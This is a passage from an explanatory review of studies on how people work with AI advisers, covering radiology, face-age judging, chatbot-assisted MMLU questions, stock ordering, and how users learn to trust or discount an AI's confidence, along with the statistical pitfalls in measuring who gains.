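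Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how a hospital should divide the work if radiologists went on using the AI in this way. In their solution, the AI decides alone when it is confident, and a radiologist usually decides alone when it isn't. Few cases go to a radiologist who can see the AI's output. The researchers did not test this policy, but it shows how a designer might get better results from people and AI without requiring users to judge when to trust the AI. However, the calculation uses radiologists' average performance, and individual radiologists differed in how they weighed the AI's advice. With AI assistance, 48% of them improved.

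### When bad luck looks like low ability

That split doesn't show that the AI helps some radiologists and harms others, because about half of them would do better with it by chance even if it had no effect on anyone. Chance can also make weaker users appear to gain more.

Suppose two radiologists are each right 80% of the time in the long run, and an AI makes no difference to either. They read 20 cases without it. One is unlucky and gets 14 right, and the other is lucky and gets 18. They then read 20 more cases with the AI, and each can expect to get 16 right. The unlucky radiologist appears to have gained ten percentage points from the AI, while the lucky one appears to have lost ten. An observer would wrongly conclude that the AI helps weak radiologists and harms strong ones.

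This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. To correct for it, researchers can test people without AI on two separate sets of cases, using one to measure ability and comparing the other with the assisted results to measure the gain. Bad luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so on average both radiologists would show a gain of zero.

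In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists from designs 1 and 2 on 15 findings. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists', on a scale from 0 to 100. They found a statistically significant association between unaided error and improvement with AI only when they measured both on the same cases. In that analysis, each additional point of unaided error went with 0.36 points more improvement, which would otherwise have been strong evidence that the AI helps weaker radiologists more.

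Caplin and colleagues guard against the problem by measuring ability and outcomes on separate sets of faces. Their control group shows how much of an early difference between people lasts without AI. In that group, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the first set scored only 4.0 points higher on the second. In the assisted group, the difference was 1.8 points. Luck on the first set would have faded equally in both groups, so it cannot explain why the difference was smaller with the AI.

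Measurement error remains a problem even with separate sets of cases. Suppose that half of a group is weak and gains 10 points from an AI, while the other half is strong and gains nothing. If a short test puts a quarter of each half in the wrong category, those labelled weak will gain 7.5 points on average and those labelled strong 2.5, so the measured difference will be 5 points instead of 10. A study that measures ability poorly can therefore miss a real effect of ability.

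Measurement error in ability can also distort the estimated effect of calibration. If two people both score 70% on a short test, the more confident one may be better at the task but have been unlucky on the test. If the less confident one then gains more from the AI, the reason may be lower ability rather than better calibration.

Caplin and colleagues tested for this by repeatedly splitting the 80 unaided faces into random halves and using one half to correct for errors in the other. The estimated effect of one standard deviation of ability on the gain went from −2.2 to −4.8 points, and the effect of calibration went from +1.4 to +1.8. Both estimates became less precise but remained statistically significant. If calibration were standing in for ability, it should also have predicted accuracy in the control group, but it did not. Before the correction, people with lower scores on a short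 reasoning test seemed to gain more from the AI, probably because the test measured some of the ability that the face-judging scores missed. The correction removed this apparent effect of IQ.

### Does ability or calibration predict which radiologists gain?

Yu and colleagues looked for a way to predict which radiologists the AI would help. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated that its effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points of harm to 1.4 points of improvement. That range is fairly wide, given that radiologists' average unaided error ranged from about 6 to 14 points. After an adjustment for chance, the half who benefited more improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

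But the researchers could not separate these two groups using what they knew about the radiologists. They used years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools to predict which radiologists would gain more. Those expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those expected to gain less improved by 0.09. Unaided error did not reliably predict who would gain either. The AI's accuracy did matter, since its inaccurate predictions made radiologists worse. This favours the system view, because the AI's errors on a given set of X-rays are the same whoever reads them.

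Yu and colleagues did not use each radiologist's calibration as a predictor. Martin (2026) added it in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, using the measure from the face-judging experiment he co-authored. The version dated November 2026 covers all 227 radiologists and the same 15 findings. To avoid regression to the mean, he compares a radiologist's gain on each patient with the ability and calibration calculated from that radiologist's unaided record on all the other patients.

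Radiologists agreed with the specialists on 90.1% of judgements without the AI and 90.6% with it, an average gain of 0.52 percentage points. The next table shows how many percentage points the gain differed by for each standard deviation increase in a trait. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if none exists, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

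| Traits in the analysis | Ability | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ability only | −0.339 (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.009 (p = 0.960) |
| Both | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |

Ability and calibration together predict the gain, but neither clearly does so by itself. The more accurate radiologists were also better calibrated (the figures imply a correlation of about 0.7). Since higher ability went with smaller gains and better calibration went with larger ones, each trait hid the other's effect when considered alone. This may help explain why Yu and colleagues found so little when they looked only at unaided performance.

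The direction of both associations matches the face-judging experiment, but the evidence is weaker. Martin looked for associations in existing data and had not registered the analysis in advance. The radiologists also differed in many ways other than calibration, so the results don't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would increase the benefit of AI. And he reports no correction for measurement error like the one in the face-judging study. The estimate for calibration also depends on which data and measure he uses:

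| Analysis | Calibration estimate | p |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | +0.493 | 0.026 |
| Design 1 only | +0.481 | 0.174 |
| Design 2 only | +0.153 | 0.302 |
| Design 3 only | +0.812 | 0.009 |
| Every radiologist weighted equally | +0.501 | 0.054 |
| Calibration measured in ten probability bands | +0.363 | 0.238 |

All the estimates are positive, and smaller samples give less certain results. But only design 3, in which radiologists always saw the AI's advice on their second look at an X-ray, has a significant result on its own. Well-calibrated radiologists may simply make better use of a second look.

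The ten-band measure tests calibration more strictly than the main measure. It checks, for example, whether findings that a radiologist considers 30–40% likely are present about that often. The main measure compares only overall averages, so a radiologist who is far too sure about some findings and not sure enough about others can get a perfect score. In the face-judging experiment, an alternative measure other than the ten-band one gave a stronger result than the main measure.

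Even if the main estimates are right, the predicted effects are small, and they measure augmentation rather than complementarity. For a radiologist one standard deviation below average in ability and one above average in calibration, the predicted gain is about 1.7 points. For one with the opposite traits, the predicted loss is about 0.7 points. Few radiologists fit either description, because those with higher ability are usually also better calibrated. The predicted gain is 0.3 points for radiologists one standard deviation above average on both traits and 0.7 points for those one standard deviation below average on both.

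## Experiments with language models: ability alone and ability with AI

In the face-judging and X-ray experiments, everyone who had AI help with a given case saw the same output. A chatbot's answer also depends on what the user types, so two people with the same problem can get different help. Users may therefore differ both in the quality of the answers they get and in how they use them.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tried to measure the ability to work with AI separately from the ability to solve problems alone. Their preprint analyses data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

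The data appear to come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), because the models, the subjects and the models' solo scores all match. Chang and colleagues took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. The questions covered maths from elementary to college level, conceptual physics and moral scenarios. Each participant answered 12 questions in one subject, three alone and nine with one of the two models. About half the participants also tried those nine alone before opening the chat. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to type out the question or put it in their own words.

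### Two abilities instead of one

Someone who gets six hard questions right may be more able than someone who gets seven easy ones right. Item response theory deals with this by estimating people's ability and questions' difficulty together. The simplest version is:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. If the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. The log odds of a correct answer are θ − b. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain everyone's answers. Riedl and Weidmann use a Bayesian version, which assumes that extreme abilities are rare, so a person who gets three out of three right does not receive an infinitely high estimate.

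They then give each person a second ability, κ, for questions answered with AI. In simplified form:

- alone: log odds = θ − b
- with AI: log odds = κ + m − b

The term m is the average boost from the language model. If people who were equally good alone were always equally good with AI, κ would not improve the predictions. But the version with two abilities predicted answers better, by about five times the standard error, according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), which reports results from a later version of the preprint.

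Ability alone and ability with AI can be distinct and still be related. Riedl and Weidmann found that the people with the highest solo ability also performed best with AI. This is evidence against *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post that claims skill at solving problems alone does not predict skill with AI. The post is by a company that sells a tool for evaluating how people work with AI.

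A high κ also does not indicate complementarity. Someone who typed each question accurately and copied GPT-4o's reply would have a high κ without contributing anything to the answers.

### Who gains, and how much

After adjusting for difficulty and ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. The raw gains in Chang and colleagues' data are smaller, at about 20 points for GPT-4o and 9 to 12 for Llama.

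Part of the difference probably comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Suppose the AI adds 1.2 to the log odds of success on every question. A 50% chance of success then rises 27 points to 77%, but a 90% chance rises only 7 points to 97%, and a 10% chance rises 17 points to 27%. The average gain over a mixture of easy and hard questions is therefore smaller than a typical user's gain on a question of middling difficulty.

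The same arithmetic affects the finding that people with lower ability gained most. The same boost of 1.2 adds 28 percentage points for someone with a 27% chance of solving a question alone, but only 8 for someone with an 88% chance. The larger gain is valuable to the weaker user, but it doesn't show that they are better at using the AI.

Question difficulty has a similar effect. Riedl and Rosas report that users went from a wrong answer alone to a right one with AI on 17–19% of the easiest questions and 31–38% of the hardest. People had fewer mistakes to correct on easy questions.

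### Whether people with AI beat the AI

Riedl and Weidmann's "synergy" is largely augmentation, so a test of complementarity also needs the models' solo scores. According to the blog post, GPT-4o scored 71% alone and Llama 39%, while people working with Llama scored 78%, higher than GPT-4o alone.

But the scores of 71% and 39% match the results of a test in which the models had to reply with a single letter. When Chang and colleagues let the models write freely, as they did in the chats with participants, GPT-4o scored 87% and Llama 64%. GPT-4o's score on high school maths rose from 49% to 85%.

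The table uses the free-text scores because they are the fairer baseline. It averages Chang and colleagues' subject results, weighting each subject by its number of questions. Where it gives a range, the two figures are for people who went straight to the AI and people who first tried the question alone.

| AI and subject | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
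| GPT-4o, all | 58% | 87% | 78% | −9 |
| GPT-4o, maths | 54% | 89% | 76–77% | −13 to −12 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | −13 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 78–79% | +5 to +6 |
| Llama, all | 61% | 64% | 69–73% | +5 to +9 |
| Llama, maths | 59% | 70% | 69–72% | −1 to +2 |
| Llama, physics | 46% | 62% | 67–73% | +5 to +11 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79% | 49% | 72–74% | −7 to −5 |

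People with GPT-4o scored nine points lower than GPT-4o alone. Compared with the single-letter baseline of 71%, the same people would appear to show complementarity of seven points.

People with Llama beat both baselines overall, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain this. But each participant worked on only one subject, and Llama was better than people at maths and physics and much worse on moral scenarios. If people had answered the moral questions and Llama all the others, they would have scored 70% without interacting, which is about what the teams scored. None of the positive results for a single subject is statistically significant. The closest is physics with Llama, where people who first tried the question alone scored 11 points above the model (p = 0.07).

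The averages do not show which users, if any, achieved complementarity. A user working with GPT-4o needed to score above 87% on a typical set of questions to achieve it, so the most able users had the best chance. Nine assisted questions are too few to tell whether a particular user did.

### Answers lost in conversation

People did worse than GPT-4o alone partly because they often didn't get the right answer from it. Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. Users had often asked a different or ambiguous question, for example by leaving out information needed to solve a maths problem.

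The earlier formulas do not cover this kind of loss. They hold the AI's advice fixed and measure whether the user follows it, but a user who asks the wrong question may have no good advice to follow. Training people to trust the AI more would not help in these cases.

Conversation can also improve the AI's answers. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model almost always got wrong by itself but the user got right after a chat. The model gave the right answer in 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% of those with Llama. Because the sample includes only conversations after which the user answered correctly, it doesn't show how often a user's wording helps.

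Riedl and Rosas argue that the benefit goes beyond passing on what one side already knew. They use partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources carry about an answer into what only one source has, what both have, and what appears only when someone combines them, which is called synergy. For example, suppose that two people each hold a red or black card, and a prize depends on whether the colours match. Seeing one card gives no information about the prize, but seeing both is enough to determine it.

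As evidence, they report that users did better with the AI than without it even on questions the AI could not solve alone. The gain was 0.80 in log odds (95% interval 0.59 to 1.01), enough to raise a 25% chance of success to 43%. They argue that delegation can't explain this gain because the AI had no correct answer to give.

That argument depends on how the researchers decided what the AI could not solve. If they used the single-letter test, the AI may get many of these questions right once it can write out its working, and users could then have improved by copying its answers. In a 60-participant pilot of Chang and colleagues' study, users switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 66 cases, and in 63 of those the new answer was the one the AI had given.

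Even synergy in this sense would not imply complementarity. Suppose GPT-4o alone gets 87 of 100 questions right. If a user working with it gets 3 of the other 13 right but 12 of the 87 wrong, the user scores only 78, less than GPT-4o alone, despite the 3 new correct answers.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what someone else knows, believes or wants. Riedl and Weidmann looked for signs of it in what participants wrote to the AI. According to the blog post, these included telling the AI how much they already knew, asking whether it might be wrong, and explaining how it had misread a request. Typing a few keywords, or asking the AI to answer "this question" without saying which, counted as signs of low theory of mind.

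People who showed more theory of mind had greater ability with AI but no greater ability alone. Intelligence or general effort should have improved both, so neither easily explains this result. The result also fits the failed conversations, in which many users seem to have forgotten that the AI could not see the question on their screen.

The size of the effect is less certain. Riedl and Rosas report that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero got no benefit from AI. They estimated the benefit at −0.07 log odds, with a 95% interval from −0.84 to 0.70. Someone with a 50% chance of solving a question alone could therefore have anywhere from a 30% to a 67% chance with AI. The top of the interval is close to the 0.80 that they treat as a clear gain on questions the AI could not solve, so these data cannot show that AI is useless to people who don't think about what information it has.

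Riedl and Weidmann also compared each person with themselves, and found that the AI gave better responses on questions where a participant did more perspective-taking than usual. Lasting differences between people, such as education or typing speed, cannot explain this result, but differences between questions could, because a question that is easy to explain may lead to both a clearer message and a better reply. In addition, some signs of theory of mind are reactions to the AI's replies, since a user can correct a misunderstanding only after the AI has misunderstood. A better reply also doesn't guarantee that the user will choose the right answer.

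There is also a simpler explanation for the link between theory of mind and success with AI. Someone who patiently typed out the whole question would give the AI what it needed without considering what information it had. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking some users to consider what information the AI has and lacks, and others just to retype the question in full. If both groups improved equally, complete questions would matter more than perspective-taking. Chang and colleagues also recorded people's confidence before each question, so researchers could check whether theory of mind still predicts success among people who are equally well calibrated.

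### Ordering stock with a language model

The stock-ordering experiment by Baek and colleagues varied who made the decisions. Each player tried three arrangements, one per game. Players ordered clothing over a series of rounds, earning money on sales and paying to store leftover stock. In one game, some deliveries never arrived. In the table, a score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock.

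| Arrangement | Who places the order | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional formula alone | Formula | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the formula's recommendation | Person | 0.466 |
| Language model that sees the formula's recommendation | Model | 0.482 |
| Person who sees the model's recommendation and reasoning | Person | 0.534 |
| Language model with a person's advice every four rounds | Model | 0.464 |

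People and the model together did better than either alone only when people saw the model's reasoning and placed the order themselves. When people could only give occasional advice, the average result was slightly below that of the model alone. The players and the model were the same in both arrangements, so the difference supports the view that a designer can create or remove complementarity by choosing who makes the final decision.

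The players improved on the model's orders in sensible ways. They departed from its recommendations most after sudden jumps in demand. When deliveries went missing, which the model did not always detect, players ordered more than it recommended. When the product was a blazer, they ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached.

The "human alone" players already saw the formula's recommendation, so the experiment measures what a language model adds to a person with a conventional tool. We can't assume that people without any help would have done worse. The formula scored only 0.376 by itself, so it may have misled some players while helping others.

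### How many players gained

Baek and colleagues' lower bound on the share of players who gained guards against the possibility that weaker players merely copied the model while stronger ones ignored it. Its general form is:

share who gain more than d ≥ the largest value of Fa(t) − Fb(t + d)

For any score t, Fa(t) is the share of people who would score t or less with the better of their own result and the model's. Fb(t + d) is the share who score t + d or less when they work with the model. With d set to zero, the formula gives the minimum share who gained anything at all:

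| Game | Minimum share who gained | 95% interval | Average individual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% | 36.0% to 80.5% | +0.048 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 12.0% to 58.0% | −0.012 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 15.6% to 66.0% | +0.022 |

Each percentage, from 30% to 60%, is the minimum share of people who benefit in one game. The true share could be higher in every game.

Game 2 shows that an average can also hide real gains. If at least 30.2% of players gained but the average was slightly negative, the other players must have lost more in total than these players gained. The same system would then have produced complementarity for some players, while others did worse with AI than the better of the player alone and the AI alone.

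However, the evidence for this is weak. Some players did not finish, which left about 21 results for each combination of game and arrangement. If working with the model had produced the same spread of scores as the better baseline, then by a standard approximation, samples of this size could still give a bound of 30% or more up to about 15% of the time, and 36% or more up to about 7% of the time. The 95% intervals all exclude zero, but this adds little support because chance alone is enough to push the bound above zero. Only game 1 provides strong evidence that individual players gained, because a bound of 60% would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

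### Whether ability with AI lasts

Riedl and Weidmann estimated κ from a single session with one model, though within that session it looks fairly general. People who gained more on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on those it could not, with a correlation of 0.80 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.96). Allowing each person's gain to depend on difficulty did not improve the predictions. But perspective-taking varied from question to question, so some of a person's ability with AI may depend on their attention at the time.

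To find out whether κ is a lasting trait, researchers would have to retest the same people several months later on new questions in more than one subject. Each person would need to use at least two models, in random order. Otherwise someone who happens to suit GPT-4o would look like someone who is good with AI in general. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that data with a single AI partner cannot separate the two. Every session would also need a test without AI, since a person who has learned more physics will score higher both with and without it. The researchers would have to keep one model unchanged throughout to tell changes in the users from changes in the AI.

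The inventory experiment does not fill this gap, because no player used the same form of assistance twice.

The tests would also have to be much longer. Suppose that people's true accuracy with AI averages 78%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On nine questions, luck adds a standard deviation of about 14 points. Even if everyone's ability stayed the same, scores from two such sessions would correlate at only about 0.34, and an observer might conclude that ability with AI does not last. To reach a correlation of 0.8, each person would have to answer about 70 questions per session. Measuring a person's gain from AI would take even more questions, because luck affects both the score with AI and the score without it.

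## Experiments on how people learn when to rely on an algorithm

People start out with different ideas about when to trust an AI. If they all learned from experience when to follow it, those differences would fade, and a system that produced complementarity for one experienced user would be more likely to do so for another. The Bayesian models described earlier suggest that this learning depends on feedback, because users who see only some outcomes can stay wrong indefinitely. Even perfect learning would remove only the differences that come from misjudging the AI, since users who are 60% and 85% accurate need to rely on the same AI differently to get the most from it.

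### Reading reliance from people's answers

To find out whether people converge, researchers first have to measure how each person uses advice. When people answer on a scale, a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 40% chance that a comment is sarcastic, and an AI puts it at 80%. If the user moves to 60%, the weight they give the AI's estimate is 20/40, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if they stay at 40% and 1 if they adopt the AI's figure.

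The average weight a person gives to advice does not show whether they change their answer a little in many cases or a lot in a few. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, separate these habits with a two-stage model. In the activation stage, a person decides whether to use the advice at all, and their activation rate is the share of cases in which they noticeably change their answer. In the integration stage, they decide how far to move, and their integration weight is how far they move in those cases.

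Two users could both place an average weight of 0.5 on advice, one by adopting half of it completely and ignoring the rest, the other by always moving halfway toward it. Suppose each starts at 10% on one case and 40% on another, and the AI says 80% both times. The halfway user ends at 45% and 60%, so their yes-or-no answer changes only on the case they were less sure about. The all-or-nothing user might change either answer. Their success depends on which advice they adopt, while the halfway user's depends more on how well their own confidence matches their accuracy.

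Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the model with over 1,100 crowdworkers. The main experiments had four tasks: dating a painting, recognising a city, spotting sarcasm and guessing whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Between 94 and 147 people did each task. For each of 32 questions, they gave an answer, saw advice and could then revise their answer. They never learned which answers were right. Some participants saw the advice labelled as an AI's, and others saw the same advice labelled as a person's. The advice came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, with some random shifts.

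People changed their answers in 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the experiment. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI or a person affected how often people used it, but had little effect on how they used it. People changed their answers more often with the AI label in the three tasks where most participants thought an AI would do better than a person, and less often in the sarcasm task, where 80% thought a person would do better. On paintings, advice raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points with the AI label and 7.1 with the human label. Users' prior beliefs therefore affected how much they benefited from identical advice, although those beliefs depended heavily on the task.

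There was little complementarity. Participants who saw the AI label ended up within about three points of the advice's accuracy in every task, above it in two and below it in two.

Measuring the weight of advice requires users to answer before they see the AI's output, but many real systems show the output together with the case, which hides the user's own opinion. Tejeda, Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers (2022) developed a cognitive model to infer people's reliance strategies in this situation. A simple calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time alone, an AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, their separate answers would agree 55% of the time. If the user's final answers match the AI's 82% of the time, the other 27 points must come from the 45% of cases in which they would have disagreed, so the user follows the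 AI in 60% of those cases.

For each user, this calculation has one parameter for ability without AI and another for willingness to follow the AI. A more detailed model could let willingness vary with the user's confidence and the AI's. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates all users' parameters together and uses the group's typical values to make the estimates less erratic for users with few answers. This also pulls individual estimates towards the average, so users may look more alike than they are.

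### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

Many AI systems report how confident they are, and their confidence is often too high. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn from experience to correct for this.

Two hundred people recruited through Prolific each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

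The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI's confidence. In every version, the AI was right half the time, and the ideal rule would have correctly judged on 97% of trials whether the AI was right.

| AI's confidence | Ideal rule | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
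| Too low | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected well for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first. By the end, after about nine minutes of practice, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

People found reversed confidence much harder to learn. In this version, the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence, so people had to abandon the assumption that high confidence meant an answer was more likely to be right. By the end, they still accepted 35% of the AI's wrong answers and rejected 27% of its right ones.

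To describe how each person learned, Li and Steyvers fitted this equation:

log odds that the user gives the AI = b + w × log odds that the AI reports

Here b is baseline trust, or how much the user believes the AI when it reports 50% confidence, and w is the user's sensitivity to the AI's confidence. A user with a w of zero ignores the AI's confidence, and one with a negative w trusts the AI less as its confidence rises.

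At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. A user with these values would give the AI a 65% chance of being right when it reported 50%, and an 83% chance when it reported 80%. After each trial, the model changes both parameters in proportion to the user's surprise:

- surprise = outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) − the chance the user gave it
- new b = old b + learning rate for b × surprise
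- new w = old w + learning rate for w × surprise × log odds that the AI reported

Suppose the overconfident AI reports 80% and is wrong. The surprise is −0.83. With the average learning rates for that version, b falls from 0.60 to 0.22 and w falls slightly, from 0.69 to 0.63. The next time the AI reports 80%, the user gives it a 75% chance of being right.

By the last trial, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 with both. These averages imply that people learned to trust the overconfident AI when its reported confidence was above about 66%, and the underconfident one when it was above about 29%. The threshold for the underconfident AI is close to the ideal 25%, but the threshold for the overconfident AI is below the ideal 75%, so a typical user would still have believed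 some reports of 70% that they should have rejected.

Experience also widened the differences between some users. In the version with reversed confidence, 44% of participants scored no more than 60% on the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other versions. Li and Steyvers call these participants non-learners. Learners and non-learners started with similar beliefs, but learners ended with an average w of −2.15 and non-learners with 0.01. When the AI was wrong, learners adjusted w about 30 times as fast as non-learners did.

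Li and Steyvers describe the non-learners as resistant to changing their initial beliefs. But their average w was near zero, so as a group they seem to have stopped treating high confidence as a good sign without learning that it was a bad one. The division between the two groups is also imprecise. On 20 trials, someone who guessed every time would have about a 13% chance of counting as a learner, and someone with a true accuracy of 70% would have about a 23% chance of counting as a non-learner.

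Even so, the results suggest that convergence depends partly on what a system requires people to learn. Most users learned a good rule when higher confidence still meant higher accuracy, but a large minority failed when it did not, even though the AI, instructions and feedback were the same. A designer with records of the AI's past accuracy could correct its displayed confidence in software, so users wouldn't have to learn the correction.

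The experiment tested discernment, not complementarity, because participants never gave their own answer about the dots. It also made discernment unusually easy to learn, because participants saw the answer immediately after every trial and a confidence score almost perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Revising beliefs when nobody reveals the answer

Many users never learn whether advice was right, and they may not know how accurate the source is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid studied this situation in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), using the same face-judging task as Caplin and colleagues. The "DGP", or data-generating process, is here the way the AI produces its recommendations.

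For each of 160 faces, 377 people estimated the chance that the person was over 21. An AI then labeled the face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. They received no feedback. The researchers told about half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and how often it was right for people over 21 and for people under 21. They told the others nothing about its accuracy.

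Participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. Augmentation, the gain over participants alone, was therefore about four points, but complementarity, the gain over the AI alone, was about −10. Accuracy showed no clear trend over the 160 rounds. Information about the AI's accuracy made almost no difference, as people who received it ended at 66.3% and the others at 66.1%.

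A Bayesian calculation gives a rough standard for how much participants should have changed their estimates. The AI answered "over 21" for 82.5% of the people over 21 and 30% of those under 21. If its errors were unrelated to the participant's, participants should have multiplied their odds that the person was over 21 by 82.5/30, or 2.75, when the AI answered "over 21", and divided them by four when it answered "under 21". The table compares these predictions with the average changes that Kovach and colleagues report.

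| Chance of over 21 before advice | AI's recommendation | Bayesian prediction | Participants' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 32% |
| 45% | Over 21 | 69% | 53% |
| 65% | Over 21 | 84% | About 65% |
| 55% | Under 21 | 23% | 47% |
| 98% | Under 21 | 91% | 78% |

People who were nearly certain revised their judgments far too much when the AI contradicted them. People who were unsure revised theirs too little, and those who already leaned toward the AI's answer hardly revised theirs.

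These departures from Bayes' rule may not all be mistakes. Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no single correct Bayesian answer, because participants and the AI look at the same face. If the AI's recommendation partly repeats what participants have already seen, they should update less in response. But the overlap seems too small to explain all of the shortfall among unsure participants. Their first answers agreed with the AI's on 62.5% of faces, compared with about 56% if their errors had been independent.

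The large revisions by nearly certain participants are harder to judge. Under Bayes' rule, a person who thinks something is impossible should keep thinking so whatever the AI says. But someone who reports a 2% chance may not mean it literally, and most people in the earlier experiment with these faces were overconfident. If participants who report 2% are wrong much more than 2% of the time, a large revision when the AI contradicts them could be sensible.

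Kovach and colleagues found that a simpler rule described the averages better. The user takes "more likely over 21" to mean that the chance is at least some threshold. If their own figure is already above it, they leave it alone. Otherwise they move part of the way towards it:

new belief = (1 − AI weight) × old belief + AI weight × threshold

The threshold describes what a user thinks the recommendation means, and the AI weight describes how much they defer to it. In the combined data, the threshold for "over 21" was 68% and the weight was 0.41. A user who started at 20% would move to about 40%, while one who started at 70% would not move. This rule captured 95% of the predictable variation in people's revised beliefs, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule.

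However, no single rule fit everyone best. The threshold rule predicted better for 62% of participants and the Bayesian rule for 38%. About 8.5% of participants never changed an answer, and another 80% changed some but fewer than half. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate gave it more weight, and those who were more confident in themselves gave it less. A difference of 20 percentage points in believed AI accuracy went with a difference of about 0.07 in weight, compared with an average weight of 0.34.

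The averages also obscure the two stages that Vodrahalli and colleagues describe. Participants changed 21.4% of all their answers and disagreed with the AI on 37.5% of faces. Even if they only changed answers when they disagreed, they did so in at most 57% of disagreements. An average move from 45% to 53% therefore combines many people who stayed at 45% with others who moved much further.

Kovach and colleagues also looked for signs that people lost trust after the AI appeared to make a mistake. In 3,122 cases, the AI contradicted a participant who was at least 90% sure and who then barely changed their answer. On the face after such a case, participants changed their answer 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% after other cases. But much of the gap probably arose because people who rarely follow the AI produce more such cases. The gap fell close to zero after the researchers adjusted for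 the round, the AI's recommendation, the participant's first answer and lasting differences between participants. A hospital that noticed the same pattern in its records could easily mistake a stable habit for a reaction to the AI's errors.

The study did not directly test whether individuals became more alike over time. But accuracy showed no trend and users' habits varied widely, so the study gives little reason to expect that 160 rounds of unverified advice will lead users to rely on it in the same way.

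### Talking to an AI that is always wrong

A chatbot can give reasons for its answer, so a user might judge its reliability from those reasons even without feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, and the researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant.

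The next table shows how often participants adopted the AI's answer in that last conversation. In experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one the participant was unsure about, and the AI was right about half the time. In experiment 3, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI was always wrong.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Followed AI that had always been right | Followed AI that had always been wrong |
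|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the AI that had been right. Without feedback, its record made no significant difference. Experiment 3 provides the best evidence because the researchers randomly assigned who got feedback. Some participants saw only a one-line hint from the AI instead of having a conversation, and their results showed the same pattern. With feedback, 25% followed hints from an AI that had been right and 6% followed hints from one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

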